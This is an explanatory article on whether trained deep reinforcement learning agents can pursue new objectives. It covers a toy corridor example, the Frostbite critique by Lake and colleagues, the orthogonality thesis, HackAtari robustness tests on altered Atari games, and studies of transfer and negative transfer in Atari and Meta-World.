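# Whether deep reinforcement learning agents can be redirected to new objectives

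## What it means to give a trained agent a new objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a board game or a simulated room. At each step it observes all or part of the environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward. A rule called the reward function determines these rewards, and training adjusts the agent to maximize their sum. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network with many layers. Over the past decade or so, this method has produced agents that outplay the best humans at Go and chess and outscore them at many Atari games.

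Most deep reinforcement learning agents are single-reward agents, meaning that they were trained on one fixed reward function throughout. The agent's objective is whatever that function rewards, such as scoring points, winning or reaching a location. Competence is the ability to score well on a particular objective, so an agent may be very good at winning chess games while its ability to lose them, or to win without moving the queen, is unknown. A trained agent given one of these new objectives may achieve it immediately, need some further training, or get no benefit from its earlier training and have to start again. Good play at the original game does not show which of these will happen.

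### A corridor of five cells

A toy case shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a corridor of cells A, B, C, D and E. The agent can step left or right, and a step against the end wall leaves it where it is. Entering E pays 1 and ends the episode; nothing else pays anything. As is usual in reinforcement learning, later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, the agent maximises

r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.9² r₃ + …

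where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on.

To do this the agent needs a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. A common way to get one is by way of a value function, an estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation, under one objective and one policy. In the corridor the value function can be a plain table, with an entry for each action in each cell: the discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent fills in the table from experience. After each step it nudges the entry it has just used towards

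reward received + 0.9 × (best entry in the next cell).

Suppose that all entries start at zero. The first time the agent stumbles from D into E, the reward of 1 pulls the entry for "right from D" towards 1. Some time later it steps from C to D. No reward arrives, but the best entry at D is now close to 1, so the entry for "right from C" moves towards 0.9. In this way value seeps backwards from the goal, one cell at a time, until the table settles:

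| Cell | Value of moving right | Value of moving left | Correct move once the goal is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 | 0.656 | right |
| B | 0.81 | 0.656 | right |
| C | 0.9 | 0.729 | (goal) |
| D | 1 | 0.81 | left |

The agent takes the action with the highest value, which is to go right everywhere, and for the old objective that is perfect.

Now suppose C gives a reward of 1 and E gives none. The agent's highest-valued action is wrong in D, and its lowest-valued action is wrong in A and B. A plain reversal of the old objective would have been easier. If E gave a reward of -1, the agent could avoid it by always taking its lowest-valued action, which is to move left. But the old objective neither rewarded nor penalized C, and the agent can't reach C from every cell by always taking its highest-valued action or always taking its lowest. The old agent will still reach C from A or B, because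 C is on the way to E. If its starts were spread evenly over A, B and D, it would succeed two times in three without having adapted, and a careless tester could mistake this for flexibility.

Compare an agent that holds a map, that is, a list of where each action leads: right from B leads to C, left from D leads to C, and so on. Nothing in the list mentions reward. Given the new goal, this agent can work backwards from C, find that the correct step is worth 1 from B and D and 0.9 from A and E, and walk the right way from any cell without one new trial. The technical name for such a map is a world model, a representation that predicts what the environment will do in response to actions. Methods that plan with one are model-based. Methods that go straight from the situation to an action or a value, as the table does, are model-free. (There are arrangements in between, such as successor features,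 which store predictions of what a policy will meet rather than what it will earn.)

An agent that plays from the screen cannot keep a table with an entry for every possible screen, because there are too many. It instead uses a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs action values or action choices. End-to-end training uses reward to train this single network to map observations to actions, without a separately built planner or a place to specify a goal. The reward function shapes the network's weights during training, but it is not part of the network and is no longer used once training stops.

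### What can change, and how to test for it

The objective is only one of the things that can differ after training. People tend to lump the differences together when they say that an agent "fails to generalise", but the consequences are quite unlike:

| Change | In the corridor | The old map | The old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | C pays instead of E | still correct | wrong |
| Rules, or dynamics | the left and right controls swap over | wrong | wrong |
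| Appearance | someone repaints the cells | correct, if the agent still recognises the cells | correct, on the same condition |

An agent that fails when the walls change colour has a problem with recognition, and its failure is not evidence that its skill is tied to its objective. An agent may also cope with many new colours and layouts while pursuing the same objective, but this does not show how it would behave under a different one.

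There are also several ways to measure how well an agent handles a new objective. Zero-shot transfer is performance on the new task with no further training. Fine-tuning is further training on the new task, starting from the old network's weights. A good fine-tuning result means little unless it is compared with a fresh network trained from scratch with the same amount of compute, since the fresh network might have learned the new task just as fast. If the fresh network gets only the compute used for fine-tuning, the comparison tests whether the old weights help the agent learn the new task. If it also gets the compute used for the original training, the comparison tests whether training on the old task first was better than training only on the new one.

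In the corridor, fine-tuning for C is quick. The old entries already favor the right direction in A and B, and a few steps out of D in each direction are enough to reverse the agent's preference there. If the goal had moved to A, the old table would slow the agent down. It would keep going to the far end until enough unrewarded visits had lowered the old entries, while a fresh agent, with no preference for either direction, would reach A sooner. This is negative transfer, in which a trained network learns the new task worse than a fresh one.

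### Information that the agent does not use

An agent can fail zero-shot and then learn the new task almost at once. The corridor shows how. The old table has no entry about reaching C, but it contains enough information to find the way there. The best value in each cell rises steadily from 0.729 at A to 0.9 at C and 1 at D. A two-line program could therefore read the table and reach C from any of these cells by stepping right where the best value is below 0.9 and left where it is above. The agent doesn't do this, because its action rule only picks the largest entry in each cell.

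(The trick works only because the corridor is a line. In an open room many cells lie equally far from the old goal and share the same value, so the values alone would not give a direction to the new one.)

Neural networks raise the same issue on a larger scale. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier, on a network's internal activations to test whether it can extract information such as the position of an object. A successful probe shows that the information is present. But the probe has the same role as the two-line program, and its success does not establish that the network's later layers use the information, still less that they would use it to pursue a different objective. Similarly, quick fine-tuning may only have had to connect existing features to new outputs. Its success is good evidence of what the network could become with retraining, but rather poor evidence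 of what the agent could do before it.

### The Frostbite goals

The best-known statement of the problem for deep reinforcement learning concerns Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared human players with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a DeepMind agent that combines an image-recognition network with the kind of value learning that filled in the corridor table. Its designers trained a new network for each of 49 Atari games, and the DQN reached human level or better on 29, but not on Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, of which only the white ones add a piece. Fish give extra points, the water and various animals are deadly, and a falling temperature limits the time. After about 924 hours of play, the DQN scored less than a tenth of what a professional gamer scored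 after two hours of practice. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score.

A higher score does not answer the objection about goals, however. Lake and colleagues asked the reader to imagine playing Frostbite with any of eleven new goals. The player might try to get the lowest possible score, come as close as possible to 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 points without going over, or only just beat a friend who is playing alongside. Other goals are to survive for as long as possible, die as fast as possible, or finish every level at the last moment before freezing. The rest are to catch the most fish, reach the furthest unexplored level, find hidden Easter eggs, touch each floe on the screen exactly once, and teach the friend to play as efficiently as possible. Lake and colleagues argued that people can take on such goals with little or no retraining, but that changing a DQN's goals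 would have "devastating consequences on performance if the network is not retrained". They expected the same if the colour or appearance of objects changed.

The article made this argument without running a DQN on the eleven goals or timing people on them. Two of its authors did play Frostbite, but only for points, and they matched or beat the professional's score within about twenty minutes.

In the strict zero-shot case, the argument needs almost no data. The DQN's only input is the screen, so no one can tell it about a new goal. It will play exactly as before, and its result on the new goal will be whatever the old behaviour happens to earn. How bad that result is depends on how much the new goal overlaps with the old one. Staying alive and picking up fish help an agent earn points, so an agent that plays well for points might do tolerably on those two of the eleven goals and very badly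 on getting the lowest score. Some of the goals would also be poor tests of skill, since any player can die quickly by jumping into the water.

Lake and colleagues granted that a network can learn several tasks and switch between them on a cue, but held that adding a task takes substantial training or reconfiguration. This is an empirical claim, though they did not quantify "substantial". They did mention work in which Atari networks shared visual features across games, with modest benefits for learning new ones. Their remark about colours is also an empirical prediction, which HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, later tested.

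### Replies, and a later experiment

The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017 with 27 commentaries. One was a reply from DeepMind, where the DQN was developed. In *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) agreed that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models, but thought agents should learn those models with as little hand-building as possible. They added that an agent also needs control processes that use the model to make decisions, which the example of the map-holder in the corridor leaves out. These processes matter most where goals vary over time, and they thought it sensible for an agent to learn them together with the model. They were also more optimistic than Lake and colleagues about model-free methods, and pointed to new techniques that had already cut the amount of play such agents need.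 Those techniques answer the complaint about 924 hours of play, but not the one about goals.

Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, accepted that the Atari networks learned each game from scratch and that humans clearly learn differently, but they attributed the difference to training. A person learning chess also learns to predict the opponent's moves and to explain positions, and gets feedback on all of it, so what they learn has to support many related tasks at once. On this view, a network trained on similarly varied tasks might become flexible without anyone building in special structure. If so, the DQN is rigid more because it was trained on a single reward than because it is a neural network.

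Lampinen and McClelland, who co-wrote that commentary, later tried something close to the Frostbite challenge on a much smaller scale. In *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (2020), they taught people a simple poker-like game with two-card hands and then told them to lose. The participants earned 64% of the best achievable result both when playing to win and when playing to lose. The researchers also trained a network on five card games in many variants, leaving out every variant in which the aim was to lose at poker. The network represents each task as a vector, and from the winning and losing versions of the other four games it learned to transform the vector for winning a game into the vector for losing it. It earned 85% of the best result when this transformation was applied to the vector for poker, with no practice at losing poker.

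A further experiment used reinforcement learning, with an agent in a small room containing objects of two colours, one good and one bad. In one type of game the agent picks objects up, and in the other it pushes them off the edge. During training red was always good and blue always bad, though for other colour pairs the agent trained with each colour as the good one. In the test, blue was good and red was bad. Using the learned "switch colours" transformation, the agent got 88% of the optimal reward in the pick-up game and 72% in the pushing game. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 42% to 95%. For each game, the researchers chose when to stop training by looking at results on the other test game, which probably inflates both figures.

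The comparison agent received a short verbal description of each task. In the test, the description said that blue was now the good colour, using words the agent had met in training but never in that combination. It scored about −93% and −80%. An agent acting at random would not be expected to score so consistently far below zero. This one was still collecting red objects efficiently, so it had kept both its skill and its old objective. Having an input for the goal was evidently not enough, although the same words worked much better (69% and 75%) when the agent used them together with the learned transformation. Lampinen and McClelland's results thus give some support to the idea that varied training can make agents more flexible, at least where the training includes the same kind of change as the test. However, none of their agents was a single-reward agent, and a six-by-six room is much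 simpler than Frostbite.

### The orthogonality thesis

Whether skill can be separated from objective also matters in the philosophy of AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, becoming more intelligent would not guarantee that a machine came to have decent goals.

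In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a narrower version in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealisations such as AIXI (a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power) and as physical machines. Second, if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any of an extremely broad range of goals. Third, the same is true of any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or indirectly. Armstrong concluded that high intelligence alone is no reason to presume that an agent will be moral.

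One argument for the thesis assumes that an agent consists of a world model, a utility function that scores outcomes, and a search procedure that looks for the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. The search procedure works the same way whatever the scores are, so replacing the utility function produces an equally capable agent with a different goal. In a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong wrote that this picture of a rational agent "maps perfectly onto the Orthogonality thesis". The map-holder in the corridor is an agent of this kind, and it plans equally well when its goal cell is changed from E to C.

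An agent trained end to end has no obvious part that can be replaced to give it a new objective. A DQN has no separate utility function, only weights shaped by about 38 days' worth of play for one score, and what the network computes about ice floes may be mixed throughout with what they are worth in points. Such networks may still form something like a separable goal, but only experiments on trained agents can show whether they do.

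Failing to find a replaceable objective inside a trained agent would not refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis, as Armstrong states it in his first step, is about which agents can exist. To get a Frostbite player that excels at catching fish, one can change the reward function and train a new network. This changes the objective in the training procedure rather than in the finished agent, which is enough for a claim about possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the name for inviting a stronger reading. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would be a claim about the goals that intelligent systems are likely to have. The essay finds some of the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper.

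Claims about likely goals need evidence about what training tends to produce. Whether a trained agent would keep its skill under a new objective is a separate question, which neither Bostrom's thesis nor Armstrong's three steps answers. An agent that lost its skill whenever its objective changed would be consistent with the thesis. It would count only against the further inference that an existing network's goal can be changed as easily as the goal cell on a map.

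## Atari agents in altered versions of their own games

### From pixels to action values

The DQN, which Lake and colleagues criticised over Frostbite, does the same job as the corridor table but uses a neural network instead of stored entries. Its input is the last four frames of the game, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It needs several frames because a single one would not show which way a ball is moving. The early layers apply small pattern detectors across the image, and later layers combine the results into one number for each joystick action. That number means the same as an entry in the table, with the game score as the reward. The agent takes the action with the highest number, apart from an occasional random move.

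During training, the algorithm stores past play in a large memory and draws moments from it at random. Each consists of a situation s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next situation s′. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, give the error that training reduces, averaged over such moments:

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the network's current number for action a, θ is its weights, γ is the discount, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next situation. θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm refreshes only occasionally so that the target network stays fixed between refreshes. The first two terms correspond to "reward received + 0.9 × best entry in the next cell" from the corridor example. Unlike a change to one table entry, each update to the network shifts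 its outputs for many screens at once.

Atari became a standard test because it let researchers check whether one learning algorithm, with no knowledge of any particular game, could master dozens of them. Researchers still trained a new network for each game, because the network's outputs predict one game's score and its input has no place to specify a game or an objective. Farebrother and colleagues note that training a single agent to play several games, or to use one game to learn another, is harder and has had fewer successes. An easier test is to keep the agent in its own game and make a small change to the game.

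### Editing a game's memory

The Atari test-bed does not include the games' source code, so researchers cannot rewrite a rule directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead overwrites the console's working memory while a game runs. That memory is only 128 bytes, and earlier work had identified many of the bytes that hold values such as positions and colours. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Other edits take more care. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both byte 21 and byte 50, but the game undoes any change to byte 50 on the next step, so only an edit to byte 21 moves the paddle.

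In 2025 the HackAtari team ran a much larger evaluation, with 17 games and 32 altered versions. Most of the altered versions were supposed to be easier than the original, or to differ only in ways that should not matter. Six kinds of agent played from pixels: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The last two train a policy directly, and IMPALA does so using many copies of the agent that play in parallel. Each network had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames (about 38 days of play), and did not learn during the test. The team also had 128 non-expert players try the original and one altered version of 15 of the games.

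The table gives some of the average scores, first in the original game and then in the altered one. (For the agents these are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarter of the episodes.)

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent pauses after each return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
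| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing, player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Bank Heist, two banks become police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

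The Frostbite result is striking given the argument about the game's eleven goals, because here the goal did not change. When the ice floes stood still, the player had fewer moves to time, and people scored more than five times higher than in the standard game, but the DQN's score fell by 96%.

### The cues behind the scores

The Pong result has the clearest explanation. The computer opponent follows the ball with its paddle, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore win by lining up with the opponent, and agents trained on the normal game rely heavily on this cue. In the altered version, the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The agent then misses the ball, even though the ball flies exactly as before and this opponent should be easier to beat.

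Delfosse and colleagues had seen the same collapse in 2024, when a PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. They also trained a new PPO network on the altered Pong from the start, and it scored 18.1. The altered game was therefore learnable, and the first agent failed because of what it had learned. They warn that importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice, would not have revealed this. The maps highlight both paddles and the ball, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent had understood the game.

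It is less certain which exact cue the agents rely on in Freeway. When the cars are frozen in the middle of the road, a chicken that only walks upward would do very well, and human players doubled their score. DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0, and PPO averaged 8, with a 95% interval from 0 to 20. When the cars were parked at the edge of the screen instead, PPO and M-DQN scored 39 and 40, better than in normal traffic, while i-DQN again scored 0. So at least some of these agents can cross an open road. Presumably they had learned to time their steps by the pattern of passing cars, and so they wait when the cars are frozen in the middle of the road. This is a guess from the scores, because the evaluation did not test which part of the picture held the agents back.

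Lake and colleagues also predicted that recolouring the objects would ruin a DQN's play. This was true for some objects but not others. Turning the boxer red, or the paddle and ball, removed nearly all of the DQN's skill. Turning every brick in Breakout red did not lower its score (123 before, 144 after). Black cars in Freeway cut the DQN's score from 27 to 10, but PPO's only from 31 to 25. Recolouring all of River Raid, a shooting game, cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368. One would expect these results if each network had tied its responses to particular shades of grey, but only for the objects it needed to find.

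### How fair is the comparison with people?

People usually scored higher in the simplified games, as the designers intended, although their scores fell by about a third in a Ms. Pac-Man maze that was new to them and slightly in Bank Heist. They were also much weaker players than the agents to begin with. In Breakout, PPO's score dropped from 391 to 4 while people's rose from 8 to 10, leaving a gap of six points. In the red-boxer version of Boxing, the agents fell from near-perfect play to around zero, level with people. They lost nearly all their skill but did not become worse than humans at the altered game.

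The human players could also learn during the test, unlike the agents, whose networks were frozen. A person who saw that the cars had stopped could try walking, notice that it worked, and carry on. The human results therefore combine transfer with some learning, while the agents' results reflect only zero-shot transfer. The comparison is still reasonable for judging how a finished agent behaves, but it does not show how fast the agent would have recovered with a little training.

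In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues compared agents trained on the original Atari games with fresh agents trained on altered versions. When a PPO agent could use only one arm in Boxing, its score fell from 90.9 to 1.9, while a fresh agent trained with one arm reached 82.2. In a different Ms. Pac-Man maze, the original agent scored 456 points and a fresh one scored 2,228. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the original Ms. Pac-Man agent followed a memorised route instead of learning to navigate, which fits the scores well.

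### Agents that coped better

IMPALA was the main exception among the pixel agents. Its average across the altered games stayed above the human level in the 2025 evaluation, and the table shows that it crossed the stationary traffic and still won at Pong. When the fish were swapped between the two sides in Fishing Derby, IMPALA's score fell from 34 to 27, while DQN's fell from 32 to −90.

The average combines very uneven results, however. IMPALA scored 0 in the altered Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. In a version of Asterix with the character Obelix, its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, but part of that increase must come from more generous scoring, because an agent acting at random also scored nine times as much as before. It is also unclear why IMPALA did better. The image network alone cannot be the reason, because the PPO agents used the same style of network and still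 collapsed in Pong. The team also had to run IMPALA in a different software setup from the other agents.

The other partial exception was a group of object-centric PPO agents, which receive information about objects instead of the raw screen, either as images that mark where each object is or as a list of positions and types. Colour changes had little effect on most of them. When a boxer was recoloured red, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while the agents with object-based images scored between 80 and 96. In the recoloured River Raid, all six object-centric agents scored about the same as in the original. This robustness comes largely from the design, because software locates the objects before the network receives any input, and recolouring an object doesn't change its type or position.

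The same agents did much worse when the rules changed. All of them scored 0 in Seaquest without enemies, and none scored above 70 in Frostbite with the floes standing still. In Pong, an agent that received its input as image planes, one for each type of object, fell only from 19 to 17, but one that received a plain list of positions fell from 19 to −20, a larger drop than PPO had on pixels. The second agent received the ball's exact position at every step, so a clean description of the scene evidently doesn't stop an agent from learning to rely on the opponent's paddle if the paddle predicts the reward just as well.

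### The console's own game modes

Many of the original Atari cartridges came with other modes and difficulty levels, which players select with switches on the console. Game designers made these for human players decades before anyone tested a neural network on them. Someone might object that the HackAtari team picked alterations that trip agents up, but that objection doesn't apply to these built-in variations.

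Farebrother and colleagues were the first to use the modes as a test of generalisation. They trained DQNs on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then had them play other modes without further training. One Freeway mode uses the same pictures as the default, but some of the cars speed up and slow down. The DQN trained on the default mode scored 15.8 there, about half the 29.9 scored by a DQN trained on that mode. The same comparison gave 259 against 754 in a Space Invaders mode with moving shields, and 82 against 1,425 in a HERO mode that starts at a later level.

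They then borrowed two methods of regularisation from image recognition. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. One method adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. The other, dropout, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. With regularisation the DQN learned more general features, and fine-tuning from those features let it learn similar modes considerably faster. Some of the narrowness therefore came from how people trained DQNs at the time, not from an unavoidable limit of the method.

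In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested Rainbow-IQN, an improved descendant of DQN, on every mode of three games: 32 versions of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. They point out that even a small rule change can matter a lot to this kind of agent, because the values it learns are sums of future rewards. A change in one part of the game can therefore alter the correct values in every situation that leads there.

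They first trained a specialist for each version, for 200 million steps, and expressed every other result as a percentage of the specialist's score. Zero-shot transfer from the default game was often substantial but very uneven. It was best in Breakout, where the default agent sometimes beat the specialist. The effect of two changes together was not simply the sum of their separate effects. In Space Invaders, the most damaging single change was the difficulty switch, which only widens the player's cannon. For many versions, particularly those with several changes at once, a specialist from some other altered version transferred better than the default agent.

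Next they fine-tuned the default agents on each new version for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the specialists' training. As a control, they trained fresh networks for equally long. In most cases the fine-tuned agent beat both the fresh network and its own zero-shot score, so the old weights did help it learn. The advantage varied a lot. It was smaller in Freeway, where fresh networks also learned a good deal in 10 million steps.

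Because they had limited computing power, Rusu and colleagues report the three best agents from a search over training settings instead of many independent repeats. Their specialists also generally fell well short of optimal play, which makes the percentages look better. These weaknesses don't seem to undermine the overall finding that an agent that plays an altered game badly at first can already have learned a lot that helps it improve.

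### Changes to what pays

Almost all of these alterations leave the objective unchanged. In Freeway, crossing the road still earns a point, whatever the cars do. The failures therefore show that the agents' skills depended on incidental details of the training game, and they are only indirect evidence about whether agents can be redirected to new objectives. An agent that loses track of the ball when its opponent pauses probably has no general ball-tracking skill that it could use for a new objective.

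Two of the simplifications are closer to new objectives than they appear. The manual for Kangaroo describes a mother kangaroo climbing to rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents learn to stay and punch monkeys, which earns about 4.5 times as much. Removing the monkeys leaves the reward function unchanged but takes away the agents' source of reward, leaving only the rescue. All six pixel agents scored below 100 in this version. In Seaquest, the agents had learned to shoot enemies. Without enemies, the only way to score is to pick up six divers and surface, and C51 fell from about 123,600 points to 0.

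The old training is only part of the explanation. When Delfosse and colleagues trained a fresh PPO network for 10 million frames on Kangaroo without dangers, it also scored 0. The joey is a long climb away, and an agent that starts by moving at random hardly ever gets far enough to discover the reward for reaching it. Fresh agents did learn the rescue once the researchers let them start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey. The original agents lacked a skill that their training had never required and that is hard for any agent to learn from reward alone when it begins at the usual starting point.

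One alteration in the 2025 evaluation changes the reward and, according to its description, nothing else. In River Raid, the player flies up a river and normally earns points for shooting fuel depots. HackAtari's *Modifications*, the project's list of its edits, lists the new reward for shooting a depot as −80 points instead of 20. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software for these games, lists the normal reward as 80, so the change is either 100 or 160 points per depot. The pixel agents' scores fell by between 51% and 61%.

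This is a failure to adapt only in a limited sense, because the agents' weights were fixed and they could not learn from the penalty. If PPO played exactly as before, a swing of 160 points on each of about 51 depots a game would account for its whole loss. Even the random agent, which has no skill to lose, scored 44% lower. The object-centric agents, which had ignored the new colours in the same game, lost about half of their points here, because knowing precisely where the depots are does not help an agent that has learned to shoot them.

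Rusu and colleagues got the opposite result in timed Breakout, one of the modes they tested. In the normal game, the player tries to clear two walls of bricks while losing as few balls as possible. In the timed mode, the player tries to clear one wall as fast as possible, however many balls that takes. The ball and paddle behave the same in both modes, and the screen differs only in showing the time in place of the score. Agents trained on normal Breakout played the timed mode better, with no further training, than specialists trained on it for 200 million steps. Like the River Raid agents, they had not switched objectives. Hitting bricks efficiently serves both aims, and the specialists had apparently found the timed scoring harder to learn from.

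Delfosse and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a description of Seaquest and its objects and had it write a new reward function that favours rescuing divers over shooting. PPO agents trained on this reward learned to earn it, which shows that the same game and algorithm can produce a more peaceful player. But the researchers trained new networks, so they did not test whether an agent that had already learned to shoot would learn to rescue divers faster or slower than an untrained one.

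## Retraining an agent after one task or many

An agent's score on a new task before retraining does not show how fast it will learn that task. Measuring that requires fine-tuning the agent and comparing it with a fresh network that gets the same amount of play. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 across the modes of three Atari games, and starting from the old weights usually helped. Other experiments had much worse results, one of them after a change that any human player would ignore.

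### Breakout with something in the background

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent to play Breakout with A3C, a method that learns a policy and a value function together from many parallel games. They then tested it on four visual variants, each with an irrelevant addition to the screen: a brick-sized rectangle, a square that changed position every 1,000 steps, green lines, or diagonals. The ball, paddle and scoring stayed the same. The agent scored 302 in the ordinary game and between 0 and 3 in the variants.

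This is another failure of recognition, like the one with the red paddle in HackAtari. Gamrian and Goldberg also tried several kinds of fine-tuning, with 60 million frames for each network: freezing some layers, retraining all of them, or replacing some with random weights. More surprisingly, the pretrained networks took at least as long to train as a fresh one. With the rectangle they did worse, struggling to pass 200 points when fresh networks reliably passed 300.

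Gamrian and Goldberg trained a separate network to translate each frame of the altered game back into a frame of the original. When the old agent played from these translated frames, with its own weights unchanged, it scored between 300 and 362. It helped that they chose among versions of the translator by how well the agent scored in the altered game. Even so, the agent's network evidently still contained everything needed to play Breakout, and 60 million frames of further training had made no good use of it.

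Gamrian and Goldberg blame overfitting to the details of the original screens. The old policy may also have hindered retraining, as the old table did in the corridor, but they did not test for this.

### Transfer between Atari games

A larger study moved networks from one Atari game to another. In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) used two relatives of DQN, called DQV and DDQN, with ten games each. They took a network trained on one game, replaced its last layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on each of the other nine games. The last layer turns the network's features into action values, so the new network kept the old features but not the old preferences among actions. They compared its learning curve with that of a fresh network:

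r = (area under the pretrained curve − area under the fresh curve) / area under the fresh curve

A value of 0 means that pretraining made no difference, and 0.5 means that the pretrained network collected 50% more score over the whole of training than a network without pretraining. The measure therefore depends on both how quickly the network improves and how high its final score is.

With DQV, 62 of the 90 pairs of games gave a negative value. Nine of the 28 positive values had Fishing Derby as the target game, which benefited from pretraining on any of the other games. With DDQN, 53 of the 90 values were within 0.1 of zero. Of the rest, 30 were negative and seven were positive.

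Pretraining on a similar game did not reliably help either. Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, but DQV's value was −0.089 from Bank Heist to Ms. Pac-Man and −0.985 in the other direction. Pretraining on Boxing helped with Fishing Derby (0.552), but pretraining on Fishing Derby made Boxing much harder to learn (−0.893). Pretraining on Bank Heist helped with Frostbite (0.729), but the baseline was low. A DQV agent trained from scratch reached only about 270 points on Frostbite, compared with about 4,300 for a human expert.

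A trained network can also be reused without copying its weights. In *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018) kept the old network unchanged and trained a new one on frames from the new game, so that its internal features would resemble the old network's. A network prepared this way from a Breakout agent learned Pong about 800,000 samples sooner than one that started with random weights. Its final score was slightly lower, though it still won by 19 points. A network prepared from a Pong agent learned Breakout in thousands fewer games than one with random weights and reached about the same final score. Some of this gain may not come from the other game, because the prepared networks had already been trained to encode the new game's frames and the random ones had not.

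Moving an agent from one Atari game to another changes the images, the rules and the objective at once, so a negative result is only weak evidence about the effect of changing the objective alone.

### Pairs of robot tasks

Robot simulations keep more things constant between tasks. Meta-World, a widely used collection that *Meta-World+* (2025) revised and standardised, has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, pushing a coffee cup or picking up and placing an object. The arm and the physics stay the same, but the objects and the reward function differ, so changing the task changes the objective and part of the surroundings.

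Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, trained agents on these tasks one after another, for 3 million steps each. They used PPO, which the Atari evaluations also used, and SAC, which learns from a memory of past actions as DQN does. Both algorithms learn to push an object past a wall when trained from scratch, but both failed completely at it after first learning to sweep an object into a hole. The same networks then did much better on a third task, closing a window.

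To see how common this was, Ahn and colleagues picked 24 tasks that a fresh network can learn almost perfectly, sorted them into eight groups by name, and ran 780 two-task experiments. They subtracted the fresh network's success rate on the second task from the fine-tuned network's. The fine-tuned network generally did worse by this measure with PPO than with SAC, and the results varied by task. With SAC, tasks that involve a plate rarely caused trouble, whether they came first or second. Pushing tasks did little harm when they came first but were hard to learn second. Sweeping tasks did harm when they came first and were also hard to learn second.

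They also ran longer sequences, one chosen to be easy, one to be hard and one random. The figures below are averages of the same difference, so −0.5 means the success rate was 50 percentage points below a fresh network's.

| Sequence | SAC, fine-tuned | PPO, fine-tuned | SAC, reset before each task | PPO, reset before each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.096 | −0.379 | −0.002 | 0.025 |
| Random | −0.193 | −0.425 | −0.014 | 0.013 |
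| Hard | −0.500 | −0.624 | −0.041 | 0.025 |

*Continual World* (2021), an earlier benchmark built on the same robot arm, measured transfer between pairs of Meta-World tasks, with a million steps for each. It found only a few cases of negative transfer, all rather small, but it excluded tasks that were too easy or too hard to learn in that many steps. The two results are probably compatible, since the choice of tasks and algorithm made a large difference in Ahn and colleagues' results. Negative transfer is a real risk in retraining a single-task agent, but its size in any one study depends partly on how mismatched the tasks are.

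### Unhelpful knowledge or a lost ability to learn

A trained network might learn a new task slowly for two reasons. First, what it learned before may be useless or misleading, as when the corridor's goal moves to the far end. This is the only possible reason in the corridor, because a table of values never becomes harder to update. Second, a neural network can lose some of its capacity to change, which researchers call plasticity loss. For example, some of its units may stop responding to any input, or its weights may grow so large that each update makes little difference.

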